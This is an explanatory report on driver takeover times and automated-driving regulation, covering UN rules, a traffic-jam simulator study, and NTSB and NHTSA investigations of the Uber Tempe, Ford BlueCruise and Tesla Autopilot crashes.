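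The formula assumes that the car closes on the other vehicle at speed *v* for 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² until the speeds match. This requires a gap of 0.35*v* + *v*²/(2 × 6), and dividing the gap by *v* gives the required time to collision. The table also shows the time to collision a human would need with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds and the same braking.

| Closing speed | Car must avoid the collision above | Gap at that moment | Average human would need |
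|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 0.8 s | 4 m | 3.1 s |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.2 s | 12 m | 3.6 s |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 2.0 s | 40 m | 4.4 s |

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car must therefore handle a cut-in that leaves 1.2 seconds before a collision. A driver looking up from a book would still be trying to understand the warning when the vehicles collided. No plausible improvement in takeover requests would give the driver enough time, so the car should resolve these conflicts itself.

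The rule does not require the car to avoid every collision below the threshold, although the car must not switch itself off and leave the driver to deal with the situation. It also does not cover a vehicle that cuts in closely and then brakes, which often happens in dense traffic when drivers squeeze into short gaps and the lane ahead slows. A separate rule requires the car to avoid hitting a vehicle in front that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut into the minimum following distance. In such cases, the regulation requires the car to reduce risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is reasonable but harder to test than a formula.

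### Adjusting the warning in a simulated jam

The ten-second rule covers problems that develop slowly enough for the driver to help. In *Measuring the Transition Window in Conditional Automation*, Gaspar, Schwarz and colleagues tested how much time drivers need in a traffic jam. Most of the researchers were from the University of Iowa, and one was from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Their study is unusually relevant because most takeover experiments involve faster traffic and an imminent crash.

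Fifty drivers aged 21 to 65 took part, 40 of them in the main experiment. They sat in a Toyota Camry inside a dome that moved to imitate acceleration. The simulated motorway had three lanes in each direction, and traffic alternated between dense flow at 55 mph (89 km/h) and jams at 22 mph (35 km/h). In the jams, the car drove itself while participants sorted emails on a phone. Their pay depended on how many emails they sorted and how well, which gave them a good reason to look away from the road.

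Each participant faced twelve takeovers, six for a stopped vehicle and six for roadworks. Each obstacle came into view when the car was 15 seconds away at its current speed, or roughly 150 m in a jam. The car gave a first notice and then a more urgent alert. If the driver did not take over by the end of the warning period, the car braked automatically.

The researchers adjusted the warning time after every takeover, separately for the two kinds of obstacle. It began at 7.5 seconds according to their description of the method, but 8 seconds according to their results. They shortened the next warning after a success and lengthened it after a failure, up to the original maximum. The first change was 1.6 seconds, and each later change was half the previous one.

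The researchers counted a takeover as successful if the driver began braking or steering at least 4.6 seconds before the car would have hit the obstacle. They derived this threshold by first testing a separate group who watched the road and received no warning. A failed takeover was therefore late compared with an attentive driver's response, but did not necessarily end in a crash.

Most participants ended with a warning of between 4 and 5 seconds, but the 85th percentile was about 6.5 seconds. About 15% failed when they had roughly 6 seconds. Success depended most on where drivers were looking. Those who happened to be looking at the road usually succeeded even with the shortest warnings. Those looking down succeeded about half the time overall. Their success rate was 82% with warnings of 7 to 7.5 seconds, but never exceeded 65% with shorter ones.

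The final values of 4 to 5 seconds are not safe minimums, because a procedure that shortens the warning after each success and lengthens it after each failure tends towards the warning time at which a person succeeds about half the time. A driver who started at 7.5 seconds and never failed ended at 4.4 seconds, the lowest value the procedure allowed, and might have managed with less. A driver who failed the second takeover, at 5.9 seconds, could not finish below 6.0 seconds even after four successes in a row. The distribution of final values therefore depends partly on the size of the steps.

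The result for drivers looking down is more useful because practice cannot explain why the longest warnings worked better. Those warnings mostly came early in the experiment, when participants had the least practice. Gaspar and colleagues conclude that disengaged drivers may need 7 to 7.5 seconds of warning.

Both this period and the regulation's ten seconds run from the first notice to the start of automatic braking, so they are directly comparable. If the longest warning in the experiment was 7.5 seconds, the regulation allows at least 2.5 seconds more. The extra time is reassuring, but almost one in five disengaged drivers still responded late even with the longest warnings, and nobody tested ten seconds. The participants also took back control a dozen times in about 35 minutes, and may have learned to look up more often. The results are for jams at 35 km/h and may not hold at 130 km/h.

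### When nobody takes over in dense traffic

The case for the regulation's division of labour is strong. A person who is reading cannot resolve a conflict within 1.2 seconds, while an automated car is already monitoring the road and can start braking. A person may be better at working out how to get past a crash scene or what a police officer wants, and such problems usually allow more time. If the person is slow to respond, the car continues to avoid collisions. At Level 2, by contrast, safety relies on the driver watching the road, so a driver who looks away removes that protection.

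The main objection is that if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car stops, possibly in a live lane. The automation then switches off, and the car cannot move away without input from the driver. If the driver is unconscious, the car stays there with its hazard lights on until somebody comes to help.

In a slow jam, this is mostly a nuisance, but it becomes more dangerous when the jam clears. Suppose traffic speeds up and the car, which is limited to 60 km/h, requests a takeover from a sleeping driver. Fourteen seconds later, the car may have stopped while the neighbouring lanes move at motorway speed. The vehicles directly behind will have slowed with it, but drivers arriving a minute later may not expect a stationary car.

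Faster systems must be able to change lanes for this reason, but dense traffic can prevent them from doing so. Suppose the car is travelling at 120 km/h and the next lane carries 20 vehicles per kilometre at the same speed. The gaps there are about 45 m long, so once the car is in one, 40 m are left to divide between front and rear. During a minimal risk manoeuvre, the vehicle behind must be at least 0.7 seconds away at the start of the lane change, which is 23 m at this speed. That leaves at most 17 m, or half a second, in front.

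Slowing down first makes changing lanes harder. If the car has slowed to 80 km/h, it should aim not to make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3.7 m/s². If that vehicle starts braking after 0.4 seconds and ends up half a second behind, the car needs a gap of about 32 m behind it, which is most of the available space. A car beside an empty hard shoulder can avoid this problem, but one in the left-hand lane of a three-lane German motorway has to find two such gaps.

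The existing rules leave some room to reduce the risk. Ten seconds is only the earliest time at which the car may begin to stop, so a manufacturer could let a car that can still drive safely continue until it reaches a hard shoulder. This would not help if the motorway section approved for automation was about to end or a sensor had failed. But when the only problem is an unresponsive driver in moving traffic, driving a few hundred metres further is probably safer than stopping immediately. The objection therefore supports finding better places to stop much more than it supports asking a distracted driver to resolve conflicts.

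### Level 3 cars on the road

Few carmakers have offered Level 3 systems. Honda was the first, leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan from March 2021 with a traffic-jam system that worked at up to 50 km/h. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, at first for speeds up to 60 km/h and from 2025 for up to 95 km/h. BMW followed in 2024 with Personal Pilot L3, limited to 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class it presented in January 2026, reportedly because demand was low and the system was expensive to build.

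The low demand is understandable, because a buyer pays for expensive sensors but can look away only on certain motorways, often only in a jam. A Level 2 system may work on far more roads for less money, although the driver has to keep watching. Buyers may therefore prefer the system that relies more on the driver's attention.

Approval under the UN regulation also does not settle every legal question. Britain, for example, keeps its own list of vehicles that count as self-driving on its roads. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes both this list and the UN approval.

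Small fleets like Honda's drive too little to establish a crash rate, even if they never crash. If a system covers *N* kilometres without a crash, the usual statistical rule puts its true rate below 3/*N* per kilometre, with 95% confidence. Showing that it crashes less than once per million kilometres therefore takes three million kilometres without a crash. Honda's 100 cars would each have to drive 30,000 km in jams, which would take 1,000 hours at 30 km/h.

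China's industry ministry issued its first permits for Level 3 cars in December 2025, covering two electric models on specified roads. A Changan model may drive itself in jams at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing, and an Arcfox model may do so at up to 80 km/h in Beijing.

The ministry is also preparing mandatory national standards for Levels 3 and 4. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standards will strengthen user training to prevent misuse. 王's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026) reports that the drafting is complete and the standard is going through approval. Training could help drivers understand when they may look away, although the warnings given on the Japanese test track did not keep everyone awake.

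### The wider UN rules of 2026

Regulation No. 157 covers one kind of automation on one kind of road, whereas the global rules that the UN forum adopted in June 2026 cover automated driving systems in general, including those of driverless taxis. According to the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, the forum adopted identical requirements under two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, countries recognise each other's approvals, so a car approved in one can go on sale in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition. The secretary of the responsible working party expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

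According to GlobalAutoRegs, the version under the 1958 agreement is UN Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It is broader than a formula for one kind of cut-in. Manufacturers must provide evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk, have their safety management audited, and monitor the system's performance after it goes on sale. This approach suits driverless taxis in cities, where no short list of manoeuvres could cover every conflict, but it makes the result depend more on how well the authorities examine the evidence.

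People can still have a role under these rules. A British drafting proposal of April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, covers how systems could respond to instructions from police officers and others who direct traffic. Some systems could hand control to a "fallback user" in the vehicle. Manufacturers could also use remote intervention or allow the officer to drive.

An amendment proposed in May 2026 revisits the earlier questions about attention and stopping. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it refers to a gaze directed at the area relevant to the driving task and to a deceleration of 4 m/s² when a vehicle falls back to a "mitigated risk condition". It also specifies that images should cover the seven seconds before and after a recorded event, which could show investigators whether a hazard was visible early enough for anyone to respond.

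Rules for automated cars have tended to be ready before many of the cars. In The Star's *UN* (2024), François Guichard, the working party's secretary, compares this with electric vehicles, which also had regulations in place before they reached the market. The FIA welcomes the 2026 rules but regards them as the start of a framework that will have to evolve, not as final proof that the technology is safe.

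## The seconds before three fatal crashes: Tempe, San Antonio and Philadelphia

Under UN Regulation No. 157, a Level 3 car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle without the driver's help. The cars in three fatal American crashes were under no such requirement and relied on a person to watch the road. In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars drove into stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) in early 2024, killing three people in total. The Uber operator had been looking at her phone, the San Antonio driver at a navigation screen, and the Philadelphia driver probably at a phone.

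The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such crashes and can recommend changes but not order them. Its reports reconstruct the last seconds before each crash from data the cars recorded. All three crashes happened at night, and none in dense traffic. They are still relevant to dense traffic because the tail of a queue also has stationary vehicles in a lane where others are driving fast.

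### Tempe: detected early, recognised late

On 18 March 2018, shortly before 10 p.m., a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system was on its second lap of a test route. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h). A 49-year-old woman began pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 m away. Hard braking would have stopped the car within about 25 m.

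The system never classified her as a pedestrian and never predicted her path correctly. According to *Blind Spot*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the crash, the system's label for her kept changing, and each change reset the tracking. The software then had to start a new series of positions, so a person walking steadily into the car's path could look like a stationary object.

| Time before impact | What happened |
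|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The system detects the woman |
| 1.5 s | She is partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer around her as if she were stationary |
| 1.2 s | The system recognises a moving bicycle on a collision course |
| About 1 s | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.2 s | The system alerts the operator that it is slowing down |
| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer left |
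| 0 s | The car hits the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

Uber's engineers deliberately put a one-second gap between recognising the emergency and alerting the operator. They were worried about false alarms, and the delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator a chance to act. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 m from the woman and travelling at roughly 19 m/s (68 km/h). If it had started braking then, at 8 m/s² after 0.2 seconds for the brakes to build up pressure, it would have hit her at about 30 km/h.

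But removing the pause alone would not have achieved this, because Uber's design also ruled out emergency braking once a crash was unavoidable. The operator was then expected to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. This restriction is strange, since braking hard can save a life even when it comes too late to prevent the impact.

The Volvo had its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had switched both off for automated driving. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber officials said the factory brake system was not compatible with theirs at the time. The NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo functions available during automated driving.

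Uber employed the operator to watch the road, but an inward-facing camera recorded her looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone at the start of the trip. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's function for detecting the driver's alertness, and the only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, after she had looked up. She began to steer within about a second of looking up, which drivers in the takeover experiments rarely managed, so her reaction time was not the problem. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact.

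Uber was developing a driverless car, but during testing the operator had to supervise it like a driver using a Level 2 system. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one less than five months before the crash. A second person might not have seen the pedestrian, but could have noticed that the operator was looking at a phone.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight of operators and measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. That ranking is debatable, because Uber had designed a system in which one bored person was the last protection against a known weakness, and it did little to check whether that person was watching.

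According to Fortune, Uber told the investigators that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. At 45 mph, the car would then have been about 80 m away from her, far enough to stop with gentle braking at 2.5 m/s². Uber's claim is plausible because the sensors had already detected her by then.

### San Antonio: three glances in five seconds

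The Ford crashes involved BlueCruise, a Level 2 system sold to ordinary drivers. It lets them take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways, at up to 80 mph, while a camera on the steering column checks where they are looking.

On 24 February 2024, at 9:48 p.m., a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford on Interstate 10 in San Antonio with its BlueCruise system engaged, following directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped ahead of him in the middle of three lanes. Its driver had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the Texas legal limit, but investigators could not establish why he had stopped. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the Honda. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph, almost exactly the 120 km/h used in the Munich experiments, and killed the Honda's driver.

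The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) lists where the driver was looking during the last five seconds. The distances in the table assume a constant speed.

| Time before impact | Distance to the Honda | Where the driver was looking |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | 167 to 120 m | Centre screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | 120 to 107 m | Road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | 107 to 53 m | Centre screen |
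| 1.6 to 1.2 s | 53 to 40 m | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | 40 to 7 m | Centre screen |
| 0.2 to 0 s | 7 to 0 m | Road |

He therefore looked at the road for one second out of five. Elsewhere, the same report gives a total of at most 0.4 seconds. That figure does not fit the report's own list and may refer to the longest single glance. The camera system stored data five times a second, so each of these times could be off by up to 0.2 seconds.

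Hard braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped the car in about 70 m. Only the first glance began far enough away for that, and the driver would have had to brake within 1.5 seconds of looking up, which is just about realistic. The NTSB cites a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens in which drivers took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond to a sudden hazard after looking away for less than 1.1 seconds, and 2 seconds after looking away for more than 1.6 seconds. The San Antonio driver had been looking at the screen for at least 1.4 seconds. If he had needed 2 seconds to respond, he would have started braking 53 m from the Honda and hit it at about 58 km/h.

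The second glance began at those same 53 m, so even a driver who reacted instantly could not have stopped in time. Steering was an option at first because traffic was light. The driver of a Chevrolet ahead of him had avoided the Honda with a quick lane change, by her estimates between 5 and 15 seconds before the crash.

Most of the driver's time to react had passed before the table begins. The road was straight and lit, and he could have seen the Honda from about 400 m away, or 12 seconds before impact. The car had twice alerted him to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second alert, the Honda was in plain view about 270 m ahead. The monitoring system sends data to Ford when the driver's state changes, and its last message came 6 seconds before impact, so he probably looked up then. One second later, he was looking at the screen again.

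A glance of this length can be enough if a driver expects trouble. In a laboratory study that the NTSB cites, people recognised hazards in road videos within half a second when half of the scenes contained one. In another study, only 1% of scenes contained a hazard, and people who saw the scenes briefly missed 57% of the sudden, obvious ones. A driver on a nearly empty motorway also rarely meets a hazard. The Honda's lights were probably on, but lights alone do not show that a car is standing still. At night, a driver notices this mainly because the car ahead appears to grow larger, which takes a longer look to see.

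The man told Ford he had definitely been paying attention to the road. He may well have believed this, since he had looked up three times in five seconds.

### A car designed not to brake

At speeds above 65 mph (105 km/h), the adaptive cruise control in Ford's BlueCruise does not respond to a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because, at long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and sudden braking for nothing would endanger the traffic behind. The concern is reasonable, especially in dense traffic, but the owner's manual does not mention the limit, according to the NTSB. A driver who has seen the car stop smoothly behind other vehicles at 60 mph has no reason to suspect that it might not brake for a stationary one at 70.

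Automatic emergency braking has no such speed limit, but it acts only when the combined camera and radar data reach the highest of six confidence levels that there is a hazard. Ford told the investigators that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that level when approaching a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. Nobody knows how close the San Antonio car's system came to reaching it, because the module that should have recorded what the sensors detected saved no data from the crash.

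Safety tests gave Ford little incentive to do better. When it built these cars, American tests of automatic braking for a stationary vehicle went up to 25 mph, and European ones up to 50 mph (80 km/h). The Mach-E did well in both. From September 2029, a US standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h), including at night. Between 62 and 90 mph, they must at least brake.

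For the San Antonio crash, the NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. A crash study puts the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. Emergency braking that comes too late to prevent a crash can therefore still save lives, as it might have in Tempe.

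### Philadelphia: eyes forward

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was using BlueCruise in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. She was travelling at about 72 mph through roadworks where the limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in that lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Prius driver was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver was getting out. Her Ford struck the Elantra without braking, and both men died.

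This time the car recorded what its sensors detected, though only for the last two seconds. At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, it was tracking a moving vehicle about 71 m ahead and to the right, probably a Hyundai Genesis whose driver had just swerved around the stopped cars and lost control. For the next second or so, it recorded no vehicle ahead. It first detected the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, at a distance of 15 m and with a confidence level of zero, when automatic braking requires a level of five. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for any driver to react. Even full braking from the moment of detection would have reduced the car's speed of 32 m/s by only about 3 m/s.

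Although the road curved, a driver with an unobstructed view could see the Elantra from at least 160 m away. Hard braking from 72 mph takes about 65 m, which at that distance leaves 2.9 seconds to notice the car and start braking. At 45 mph, braking takes 25 m and leaves 6.7 seconds. The higher speed therefore reduced the driver's time to react by roughly half. She may have had less than 2.9 seconds, because the Genesis could have hidden the Elantra at first, and the NTSB could not determine when the Genesis changed lanes.

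Alcohol was clearly a factor. A hospital measured 0.126 grams per decilitre in her blood serum about three and a half hours after the crash. Serum contains more alcohol than whole blood, so the investigators divided this by 1.2 to get 0.105. They then added what her body would have broken down since the crash, at 0.01 to 0.025 grams per decilitre an hour, which gave 0.14 to 0.19 at the time of the crash, about twice the Pennsylvania standard of 0.08. A test also found the active ingredient of cannabis, but nobody documented when that sample was taken, so it is hard to say how much it affected her.

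Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence. Newsday reported that the case was still pending, with no trial date.

Automation may have made her impairment harder to notice. Drunk drivers often weave, but BlueCruise kept the car in its lane at a steady speed. Ford has a separate function that detects drowsiness from irregular steering, but it works only while the driver is steering.

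### What the camera missed

In both cars, the monitoring system classified the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds. It applied its rules correctly each time, so the rules themselves are worth examining.

BlueCruise warns a driver who has looked away from the road for five seconds without interruption, but a 0.2-second look at the road resets the clock. In theory, a driver could look at a screen for 4.8 seconds out of every five, covering 160 m each time at 120 km/h, and never receive a warning. In the last five seconds before the crash, the San Antonio driver's longest look at the screen lasted 1.6 seconds. That is far below the warning limit and also below the two-second maximum that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) recommends when designing in-car displays. His looks at the screen were dangerous because he hardly looked at the road between them.

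The NTSB counts 14 to 20 seconds in which the driver looked away during the last 30 seconds before the crash. Some of this must have happened slightly earlier, because the first alert came 29 seconds before impact, after he had looked away for at least five seconds. The total is plausible over about 35 seconds, and still means he was looking elsewhere for around half the time.

Euro NCAP, the European car-testing programme, has stricter criteria for its top ratings. A car must warn a driver who looks away for three seconds, or whose shorter glances away add up to ten seconds within 30 seconds. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two full seconds.

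These criteria might not have prevented the San Antonio crash. The three-second rule would have brought the second alert forward by at least two seconds, to a point about 330 m from the Honda. The ten-second rule would have triggered a warning by then or soon after, unless the driver had looked at the road for two seconds between the alerts. If he had, the count would have restarted and reached ten only shortly before the impact, if at all. The two-second reset may be the most useful of these rules, because a driver who has to look at the road for two seconds is much more likely to notice that a car ahead is not moving.

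According to the camera system, the Philadelphia driver had been looking through the windscreen for the whole five seconds, but a picture taken two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Her phone records show no call or text at that time, but they would not show the use of most apps, and investigators could not examine the phone.

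To test this explanation, the NTSB put another person in the same position in an identical car and asked him to look at a phone on top of the wheel. The system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield" every time, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera is on the steering column and faces the driver, so it can measure the direction of the driver's gaze but cannot see an object between the wheel and the windscreen. The driver in the crash had received an alert for looking away 26 seconds before it, and the investigators think she probably held the phone this way to avoid another. Tesla drivers in the insurers' trial similarly learned how quickly they had to respond to warnings.

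A better camera position would solve only part of the problem, because a driver who is drunk or thinking about something else can look straight at a stopped car without reacting. Ford did not design its camera system to detect impairment or drowsiness. Where a driver looks is a better sign of readiness than hands on the wheel, but neither shows that the driver has understood the traffic.

### The Board's recommendations and Ford's reply

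In March 2026, the NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both Ford crashes and attributed that failure partly to overreliance on the automation. The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed to the San Antonio crash. The car's speed and the way Ford had combined BlueCruise with its speed-limit function contributed to the Philadelphia crash.

That function can read speed signs and adjust the cruising speed, but drivers can leave it off while using BlueCruise or set it to allow up to 20 mph above the limit. It was evidently off in Philadelphia, because it would have capped the speed at 65 mph. Drivers can also switch off automatic emergency braking while BlueCruise is on. Neither driver had done so, but there seems to be no good reason to allow it when drivers are likely to be less attentive.

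The Board made six new recommendations:

- NHTSA should require driver monitoring that adds up short glances, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and warns early enough to keep drivers from looking away for long.
- NHTSA should require Level 2 cars to record what the automation and its warnings were doing before a crash.
- NHTSA should require these cars to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes automatically.
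- The US Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds that match what the systems can do.
- Ford should improve its driver monitoring in the same ways.
- Ford should keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and limit speeding more strictly.

It also repeated an earlier call for new cars to detect drunk drivers. NHTSA missed Congress's November 2024 deadline for a rule on this.

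The case for better records is strong. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post in an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when investigators called. Without Ford's help, the investigators could not have established that BlueCruise was on. Other crashes of this kind have probably gone unreported.

Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report on the website of the broadcaster KVIA. Ford also pointed out that one of the drivers was drunk and said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", according to David Shepardson of Reuters. NHTSA said at the time that it had three investigations into BlueCruise pending.

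Ford's statement is compatible with the findings, but it is a weak defence. Apart from the failed recording in San Antonio, the systems seem to have worked as Ford designed them. The cruise control was not meant to brake for a stationary car at that speed, and the camera was meant to accept a glance of 0.2 seconds. The criticism is that a driver could follow the system's prompts, receive no further warning and still be unaware of a stationary car in the lane. Ford's design was also better than some, and the NTSB praises it for limiting hands-free driving to suitable roads and for monitoring drivers' eyes rather than only their grip on the wheel.

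### From an empty lane to the tail of a queue

Witnesses and police described the San Antonio traffic as sparse and found no congestion in Philadelphia. The Tempe pedestrian was crossing a city street late in the evening. Only some of the lessons from these crashes apply to dense traffic without adjustment.

Adaptive cruise control should do better in a queue that forms gradually. If the car ahead brakes to a stop, the sensors have already detected it moving, so Ford's rule about stationary vehicles does not apply. The rule matters when a car reaches the end of a standing queue without following another vehicle, or when the vehicle it is following changes lanes and reveals the queue.

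Drivers are also more likely to expect stopped vehicles in rush hour, which should make short glances more useful. But a commuter whose car has stopped behind the same queue every morning may expect it to stop again. A free lane like the one that saved the Chevrolet driver in San Antonio is unlikely in rush hour, and hard braking endangers the vehicles behind.

Regulators remain concerned about crashes into stopped vehicles. In September 2026, US authorities opened an investigation into openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five such crashes. Owners install it on a separate device in an ordinary car, so the carmaker has not designed the complete system they supervise. An open investigation does not establish that the software was at fault.

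The earlier example of the hidden van shows how a brief glance away in dense traffic can leave a driver too little room to stop. The vehicle in front swerved and revealed an obstacle 117 m ahead, or 3.5 seconds away at 120 km/h. Suppose the driver had just looked down at a navigation screen and looked up 1.6 seconds later, as the San Antonio driver did. The obstacle would then be 64 m away, but the car would need 69 m to stop.

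## Tesla's supervised driving in city and motorway traffic

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system that drives in cities as well as on motorways, whereas Ford limits hands-free driving to mapped motorways. The person supervising Tesla's system must therefore watch for traffic lights, cyclists and crossing cars as well as the vehicle ahead. After an investigation that began in August 2021, the US regulator NHTSA concluded that Tesla's older system, Autopilot, did too little to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA is still examining Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

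### Two systems that need the same supervision

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes Autopilot as a combination of Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Autopilot is most useful on motorways, but drivers can also switch it on elsewhere.

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can follow a route, steer, change lanes and park, according to Tesla's description in Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). It also turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights. It detects other road users with cameras alone, without radar or lidar.

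Tesla's Full Self-Driving and Autopilot both need a driver who supervises throughout, although those names suggest otherwise. The Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that Tesla added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving" after regulators and car experts complained that the name was misleading. Tesla has also largely dropped the name Autopilot in the United States, and Jalopnik's *Driver Killed When Tesla Using 'Autopilot' Crashes Into Pond* gives the replacement as "Traffic-Aware Cruise Control and Autosteer".

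Autopilot originally monitored attention by measuring how hard the driver's hands turned the steering wheel, since even a slight force showed they were there. A driver can do this while looking at a phone, so newer versions also use a camera above the mirror to check where the driver is looking. An inattentive driver first gets a message on the screen, then flashing and beeping. If the driver ignores these, the car switches off the steering assistance for the rest of the trip. If the driver still doesn't respond, it slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. Tesla drivers in the American insurers' trial soon learned to respond just in time to keep the warnings from escalating.

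### Less time to correct the car in a city

A supervising driver often cannot tell that the car has missed a hazard until it fails to slow down. Suppose the car normally brakes for a red light at a comfortable deceleration *b*, and the driver can brake at a harder deceleration *a*. The driver's time to notice the mistake and start braking is the time between the point where the car should have begun to brake and the last point where hard braking still works:

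time to correct = (v / 2) × (1/b − 1/a)

With *b* at 3 m/s² and *a* at 8 m/s², this gives 3.3 seconds at 113 km/h and 1.4 seconds at 50 km/h. In the city, the car should begin braking 32 m before the stop line, and the driver's last chance to brake in time comes 12 m before it. The drivers in the manufacturers' road data, who were probably alert testers, took 1.14 seconds on average to take over. A driver that quick would have about 0.3 seconds to realise that the car was not going to stop.

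Drivers can avoid this problem by braking earlier, but they will then often interrupt a car that was about to stop by itself. Drivers who brake early at every red light gain little from the automation, and each correct stop makes waiting seem safer, so most will probably learn to wait.

Some conflicts leave the driver less than 1.4 seconds. A pedestrian may step out from behind a parked van 15 m ahead, or the car may begin to turn left across the path of an oncoming vehicle that it had seemed to be waiting for. In dense traffic, several such conflicts can develop at once, and a driver who is checking a cyclist on the right cannot also watch for a gap in the oncoming lane. Tesla's display shows the vehicles the car has detected, but reading it takes the driver's eyes off the road, and the car may not give way to a vehicle it displays. In the simulator study from Xi'an, drivers took over more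 slowly in the city than on the motorway.

### What 956 crash reports showed about Autopilot

NHTSA opened its Autopilot investigation in 2021 after Teslas had driven into scenes where emergency crews were working. It widened the investigation in June 2022 and closed it in April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been on.

The investigators excluded 489 of these, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. The crash counts in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) imply that the excluded crashes also include 75 involving an early version of FSD. The findings therefore mainly concern Autopilot and provide little evidence about supervision in cities.

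The remaining 467 crashes fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. In 145, the car lost grip, for example on a wet road. In 111, the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident. The first group included all 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, the investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. The last column of the table shows how much of that time would have been left for a driver travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h) to start braking, assuming a stationary hazard and a deceleration of 8 m/s².

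| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Time left to start braking at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s or more | 19 | 8 s or more |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 | 3 to 8 s |
| 2 to 5 s | 42 | 0 to 3 s |
| Less than 2 s | 8 | None |

At that speed, an attentive driver would therefore have had at least three seconds to start braking in more than half of these crashes, and longer at lower speeds. Yet among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers had not braked or had started less than a second before impact. The figure for steering was 78%.

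These percentages cover only drivers who crashed, not the many who braked in time. The investigators also knew where the hazard was, while a driver at night may see lights well before realising that the vehicle is stationary. Still, inattention is a much more likely reason why so few drivers reacted to hazards that had been visible for five or ten seconds. NHTSA also found that these drivers had met Tesla's criteria for attentiveness, so the checks had missed the people who most needed a warning.

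The accidental switch-offs happened when a driver turned the wheel firmly enough to cancel Autosteer. The cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody was steering it. Of the 55 such crashes that the investigators studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. UN Regulation No. 157 forbids a similar partial switch-off at Level 3.

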